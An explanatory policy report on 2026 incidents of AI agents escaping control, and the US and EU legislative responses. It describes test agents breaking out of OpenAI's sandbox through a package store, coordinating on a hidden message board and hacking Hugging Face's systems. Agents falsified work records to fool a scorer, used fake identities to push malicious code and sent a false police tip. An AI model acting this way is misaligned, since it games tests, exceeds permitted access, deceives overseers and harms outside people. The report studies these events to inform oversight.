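# Rogue AI agents and loss of control: how credible the warnings are and how they should inform policy

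## What loss of control means and how it became a policy question in 2026

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably correct, limit or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It can range from a program running for an afternoon outside the limits its operators set to people permanently losing the ability to intervene. Researchers have worried about the severe end of that range for years. Legislators took up the issue in earnest after July 2026, when AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

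### Agents, sandboxes and reward hacking

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other programs. Older autonomous machines followed a known set of rules, which made them fairly predictable, as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out. Current agents run on large language models, whose workings are hard to observe and which may respond differently to the same input. They also pursue more complex objectives over much longer periods.

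An agent stack is a system in which many agents assign, supervise or check one another's work and people oversee only part of the system. In a software company, one agent might split a job into pieces, ten more might write the code and another might review it, while an engineer reads the summary at the end.

Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other agents and outside systems. An agent that writes software needs to install software packages, so OpenAI gave its agents access to an internal package store, according to its technical report on the July incident. The agents got out of the sandbox through that store. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

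Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that calculates postage. An automated test expects the answer 12, but the program returns 10. The agent changes the 12 in the test file to a 10 and reports that every test now passes, but the program still charges the wrong postage. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem in both training and testing. It happens because the training process rewards whatever passes the check.

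Misalignment, the broader term, means that a model pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The postage agent is arguably a minor example. People who agree on every fact about that agent still disagree sharply about whether a habit of gaming tests is informative about any larger and more lasting aims a model may have.

### How much control, and over what

Official and expert bodies have defined loss of control in conflicting ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected several of these definitions. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". On a plain reading, the postage agent has already met that standard. The Gladstone Action Plan, a set of policy proposals from 2024, uses a much narrower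 definition: a system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact. Nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to that. The definitions also differ on whether the system must be smarter than people and whether control can be regained once lost. Stix and colleagues worry that such loose usage will lead people to raise false alarms over minor events, making a serious loss of control seem like fantasy.

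Their remedy is to sort events along two axes. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on these axes and drew out three degrees:

- **Deviation:** an event that causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and that falls below the economic threshold US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
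- **Bounded loss of control:** an event that causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** an event of maximal severity that is also permanent. Human extinction is their example.

The scheme is rough, and Stix and colleagues say its boundaries are inexact. They used economic damage as a stand-in for both axes, which makes it a poor guide to persistence in particular. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, which leaves no obvious place for a takeover in which AI systems gain decisive power over people and institutions against their will but everyone survives.

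Still, the classification helps clarify who is claiming what. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, considers the July incident alarming but grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the economic damage was minimal, which makes it a deviation. In the same essay he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be bounded loss of control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was talking about strict loss of control when he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, a remark that appears in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Evidence for the first of these events is not evidence for the other two without an argument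 connecting them.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They argue that the literature, including the work of Stix and colleagues, discusses loss of control at length without establishing what control is. They define control starting from people rather than machines, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They name four conditions for it. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the system that person or group relies on must also have sufficiently compatible goals.

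On this account, asking whether "we" have lost control makes sense only if we say who and at what level. In July, OpenAI lost control of a test environment but not of the company. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, although it wasn't running any of the agents, and most other people lost nothing. Chin and colleagues also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. It is not always clear how the first would lead to the second, though writers on the subject often imply that it does.

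That last point seems right, and it puts a fair burden on anyone forecasting catastrophe. But the definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has long been possible, with AI far below human ability. Such a broad term helps in analysing an accident, but it is much less useful to a legislator who has to decide which events should trigger emergency powers.

### Four claims that often travel as one

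The press reports of July show how quickly distinct claims merge. On 22 July, two articles described the same disclosure in different terms. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) used the language of rebellion, while *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) described an accident in which a model broke into another company to cheat on a test.

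Under a phrase like "went rogue" there can be four different claims:

1. An agent broke a rule.
2. Its operators failed to notice.
3. They could not have stopped it.
4. Nobody could regain control afterwards.

The postage agent shows how different these are. It broke a rule when it edited the test. If the developer shipped the program without looking at the changes, the operator failed to notice the edit. But the developer could have stopped the agent at any moment with a keystroke, and can still restore the old test file from a backup.

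OpenAI's own account of the July incident confirms the first claim, that the agents got around controls meant to hold them. It also supports the second, although staff did see early warnings. They traced the odd activity to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run, so the failure was partly in understanding what they saw. OpenAI then detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended, and began containment the next day. Nobody tried and failed to stop the agents during the intrusion, so there is no direct support for the claim that they were unstoppable. The claim that nobody could regain control is false in this case.

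Failing to notice a loss of control still matters. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see. An operator who doesn't know that something is wrong won't know to press the off switch. This gap in detection underlies the worst case in the literature, a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model keep running without authorisation and outside the developer's monitoring.

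### Why a stack may be harder to control than one agent

Delegation is the clearest reason. When one agent passes work to a second and the second to a third, the third may never receive a restriction that the engineer gave the first, such as "leave the customer database alone." This can happen even if every agent follows the instructions it receives. Chin and colleagues would call this a failure of vertical alignment, where the goals of the parts stop serving the goal of the whole.

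Agents may also share equipment, and isolating each one does little good if they can all communicate through it. OpenAI ran its test agents in separate sandboxes and never meant them to work together. But many of them held the same credential for the package store, and they used it to leave one another notes. Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who examined the episode, puts the number of agents on this improvised message board at about 1,200 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

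Control also depends on speed. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. A security team that reviews its alerts the next morning would have missed the cheat's entire development. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the people in charge may have a good loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and still lose control because the loop is too slow.

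No person can read 70,000 messages in time. AI can help check them, but only as far as the checking model is reliable. A model that resembles the agents it reviews may miss the same problems they do, and the agents may learn to manipulate it instead of doing the task. In July, the agents spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

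Stacks can also be easier to control in some ways. Shared equipment gives operators a single place to cut the connection, and a message board leaves a written record that a lone agent would not. OpenAI also maintains that the automated guardrails on its public products, which it had left out of these tests, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, using AI to check AI would have worked here. Stacks are harder to control when nobody has designed oversight for them, but it is unclear how much harder they are when somebody has.

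### From July to November 2026

California and the EU had already addressed loss of control before it became a subject of political argument in the summer of 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 lists it among the safety incidents that developers must report, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that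 safety work and oversight can keep up. On 26 August Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, published the first independent report after spending six days at OpenAI. In September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, and two days later President Trump rejected their call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Into the autumn Congress had bills to consider ranging from a Stop Rogue AI Act to a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

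The White House refused to slow AI companies down, but it did not refuse all oversight. Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Garekar (2026) argues in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that his larger reason was rivalry with China. Someone can oppose a slowdown for that reason and still take the risk quite seriously. By the end of September, Trump had signed a voluntary accord with six AI firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

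The calls for a slowdown are also based on two separate concerns, recursive self-improvement and the July incident, which are easy to confuse because both were raised in the same summer. The employees' statement never mentions Hugging Face. Its signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems, with little human work, do the research that makes the next systems more capable, and progress outruns anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Amodei gives self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down and the July incident as his second. Someone could find either reason unconvincing and still accept the other.

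Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Few of the critics would dispute this, but they disagree with Amodei on three questions.

One question is what the incidents show. They may be a warning shot, a limited and visible failure that signals a larger one may follow, or they may be what happens when a company switches off safeguards, gives every agent the same key and dismisses the alerts. Another is whether anyone can know that agents will be able to seize large parts of the internet within a year, or give a meaningful probability of extinction. The last is what a government should do with a forecast it cannot verify. It could slow the developers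 now, wait for a fixed trigger, such as a test result, before stricter rules take effect, or focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source.

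## What AI agents did in the 2026 incidents

The best-documented incident of 2026 began in early July, when OpenAI was running a routine test of its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. The instructions said that getting the flag any other way would count as a failure.

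Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because a flaw does not always allow a break-in and it can be hard to tell in advance whether it does. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

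### Notes in the package store, May to July

Agents had left each other messages before the July agents did. OpenAI traces the practice to a training run on 12 May, when an agent needed a file it could not access and left a note in the company's internal package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had accessed the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the unauthorized access.

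On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store. Staff looked into an alert the next day and let the run continue. The agents kept their access until 4 July, when their traffic knocked the store offline. Staff then shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the vulnerability to the store's maker. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. Testing resumed on 7 July with a fresh copy of the store that had none of the old messages.

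### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Wijk and colleagues, of METR and Redwood Research, report that about 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual filters against hacking.

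Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where others could find it. Another agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Three hours after the first post, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. The total eventually reached about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a second, automated check would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained without the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running such a check, yet most of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to get past it.

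On 9 July a newly arrived agent with a large computing budget took over much of this research and began handing out assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. It assigned teams to try to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of the agents' work, and interfere with the grading. Agents made progress on all of these, but by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

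Some experiments needed an agent willing to fail its own task. Coordinating agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One told a volunteer to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent still had a very large budget but judged that its chances were already poor, and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Several agents crashed or disabled their own runs for these experiments.

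The agents also developed working rules that let them place a hold on shared equipment or veto another agent's plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. Others confidently predicted when their machines would next reset and were wrong. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have, but find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

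The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking for records of earlier test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked, and some thought Hugging Face might hold them. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. By about 16:00 UTC another agent was running its own commands on the company's live systems.

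About 700 agents took part in the attack, and hundreds of them stopped what they were doing to join. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

OpenAI gives the fullest account of how far the agents got. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from one worker to administrator access on several clusters (groups of machines managed as a single system). They also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, but it never went into the company's code. They took over one customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a base. They also stored files in a user's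 account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the main coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

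The daily totals in Hugging Face's post-mortem add up to 17,613 actions. The attack ran over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the stolen credentials, hired forensic specialists and went to the police. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

When the attack became public, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

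### Why the agents joined, and whether any objected

Most of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 showed interest in finding a solution to their task or records of other runs, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The categories overlap, and the researchers did not have time to inspect the classifications closely.

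Both accounts describe what amounts to cheating on a test, but they differ on the main motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

The agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their task. In the samples Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people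 to get around security), and the first complied.

Such restraint was rare. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent wrote that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. None looked for a way to report what it had seen. Some instead raised their concerns with other agents on the message board.

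The agents also falsified records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, some entries did not match what the agent had done. The false entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the method, and their stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but rarely about hiding from people. In some exceptions at Hugging Face, agents attached bland, dishonest descriptions to malicious code.

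### Access to OpenAI's own cluster

After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents regained administrator credentials for OpenAI's package store on 13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents broke out onto the machine running the store and moved through connected systems. The same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the store.

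The intruding agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and access tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and other secrets. They also created network connections that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

This activity, not the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything running on the research model and related models, but it later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

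OpenAI then reviewed its training records and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the practice site offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of such messages stayed fairly steady during training, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

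### How far the outside inquiry reached

Almost everything known about the agents' reasoning comes from one investigation, whose scope OpenAI set. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and could examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the notes in May and the takeover of the research cluster. The scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims, so the account of 19 July relies on the company's word.

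OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It allowed the researchers to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They say the company removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they were aware that too harsh a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

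No team could have read the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers therefore gave much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the reviewing agent did not explicitly call an act malicious or deceptive, though it was plainly both. The researchers did not catch any reviewing agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

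These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The reported size of the message board is fairly reliable, since the researchers had a copy of the board and could trace nearly all of a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. Hugging Face's investigation separately confirms the attack. The claims that some behaviors were rare or absent, such as reasoning about how to deceive people, are much weaker, because they depend on AI reviewers having found every example.

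### Fake identities in a British government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in one sustained effort by a single agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

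In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their own AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

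The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that a file was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

To test the models' full capabilities, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought it needed to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

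On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. It remains unclear when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people and when it thought they were part of the exercise. AISI later replayed the scenario to explore this question.

### A wiki, a police tip and a deleted database

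In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026), which had stayed secret for weeks, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). The agents had behaved similarly in the package store, but this time the message board belonged to someone else.

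Anthropic also said over the summer that its model Claude had hacked three companies. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* lists this announcement among the events leading up to the AISI report. On 9 October Anthropic described more cases, which Cross (2026) summarises in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*. Its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state government website to get data without paying for it. Sending a false tip takes no hacking skill, but it can waste police time or bring officers to an innocent person's door.

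Agents can also do damage outside tests. In April a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the entire live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor and had misinterpreted a routine task. PocketOS was down for 30 hours and lost a significant amount of data. The agent wasn't trying to cheat or hide anything, but PocketOS's customers suffered more obvious harm than anyone AISI's agents had targeted.

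Smaller failures of this sort occur regularly. The AI Incident Database (2026) logged seven cases of agents and coding tools going wrong in ordinary work between February and April. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. In another case, an OpenAI agent published a secret access key while trying to get another team's work.

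It is much harder to say how common such incidents are. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, cited by Mawson, has recorded 30 since 2022, including deleted files, unauthorised payments and interference with shutdown controls. Cross cites a survey by the security firm Salt Security that measured something different. Nearly half of the security and technology professionals surveyed said an agent had taken unauthorised action in the past year, but that figure combines confirmed and suspected cases.

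The lists also depend on who chooses to report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from the documents Anthropic publishes about its models and only three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more, or Anthropic may simply publish more. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems cannot show how often they happen or whether they are becoming more frequent. Similarly, the growing number of published AI incidents in 2026 cannot show that incidents are becoming more frequent.

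The main incidents differed in where they happened, which protections were in place, who noticed and what harm followed:

| Incident | Setting | Safeguards | Who noticed | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's internal hacking test | Sandbox on, but agents got out; hacking filters off | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | Live systems breached; credentials, private data and code taken |
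| OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | OpenAI's internal hacking test | Sandbox on, but agents got out; hacking filters off | OpenAI's security monitoring | Administrator control lost; cluster rebuilt; no reported effect on customers |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Government hacking test | Internet access allowed; hacking filters off | AISI's security staff; separately, a project maintainer | Real people deceived or targeted; no lasting harm found |
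| German-language wiki, made public in September | An outside website | Unclear | Reuters made it public | Wiki taken over |
| Anthropic's cases, disclosed 9 October | Police, federal and state services | Unclear | Anthropic disclosed them | False police tip; forbidden form sent; data taken without payment |
| PocketOS, April | Ordinary commercial use | Standard product; nothing stopped the deletion | The company, when its service failed | 30-hour outage; significant data loss |

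## What the policy proposals would require

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that followed the summer's incidents. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

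The proposals differ mainly in what would trigger government action, who could act, what they could order and when the power would start. They also differ in how much they depend on a forecast. A legislature that forbids companies to build a system has to predict the danger, while an official who shuts down a system that has already escaped is responding to an event.

### What governments can already do

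The EU already has legal powers over the most capable AI models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December over their agents' hacking during tests.

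It is unclear whether the Act covers such cases. Some lawyers argue that it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Hugging Face attack, for instance, began in an internal test.

The US government has mostly made requests of AI companies. In June President Trump signed an order asking them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier (most advanced) models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing these models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the tests covered or what would happen if a model failed one.

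On 29 September the White House added another executive order and the voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In these official titles it just means AI, not a system far beyond human ability.

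The government has also shown that it can cut off access to a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could get it to identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

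That episode was about people misusing a model, not about agents escaping control, and officials used a trade tool because they had no law written for the purpose. They acted on a reported weakness in a particular product, so they did not need to predict where AI would be in a year.

### Shutting a system down in an emergency

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm,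 after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

A company without a working switch would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignores a shutdown order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call. Loss of control is one of the emergencies that would justify an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so the practical start date depends on how quickly the agency writes them.

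If the agency's rules defined loss of control as broadly as Hawley and Blumenthal do, almost any misbehaving coding agent would qualify. With a definition as narrow as the Gladstone Action Plan's, a shutdown order would come too late to work.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says the bill closes a gap because no law guarantees that the companies can shut a system down. His argument is reasonable, but a kill switch would have done little in July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know an attack was happening, and no official could have ordered the shutdown of agents that nobody had identified.

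A switch held by the developer works on models running on machines the developer owns or can cut off. It may not work on copies running on hijacked computers, the form of rogue deployment that worries people most, or on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Other members of Congress have proposed similar bills. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, are sponsoring the Stop Rogue AI Act. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill, but senators did not expect it or the other AI bills before them to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

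### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether the government sets standards that models must meet.

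Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Developers' duties under the FRONTIER Act would depend on their size. Those duties include publishing model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results), managing catastrophic risks, submitting to independent audits and reporting serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act would also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the policy blog Policy Gradients.

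The power over development matters because the July agents were running inside OpenAI's own test, so a regulator that could act only on a product's release could not have intervened.

The July version would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer restricts stronger state laws in this way. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would examine the models and the government could block one, but the government would not define in advance what counts as safe enough.

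Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would set up a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Here too, independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

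Senator Schiff had explained the motive in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), citing developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". The senator also favoured putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Those monitors might have helped in the July attack, but the requirement for approval before release would not have, because the research model that carried out most of the attack was still unreleased.

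#### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. They have not yet introduced it as a bill.

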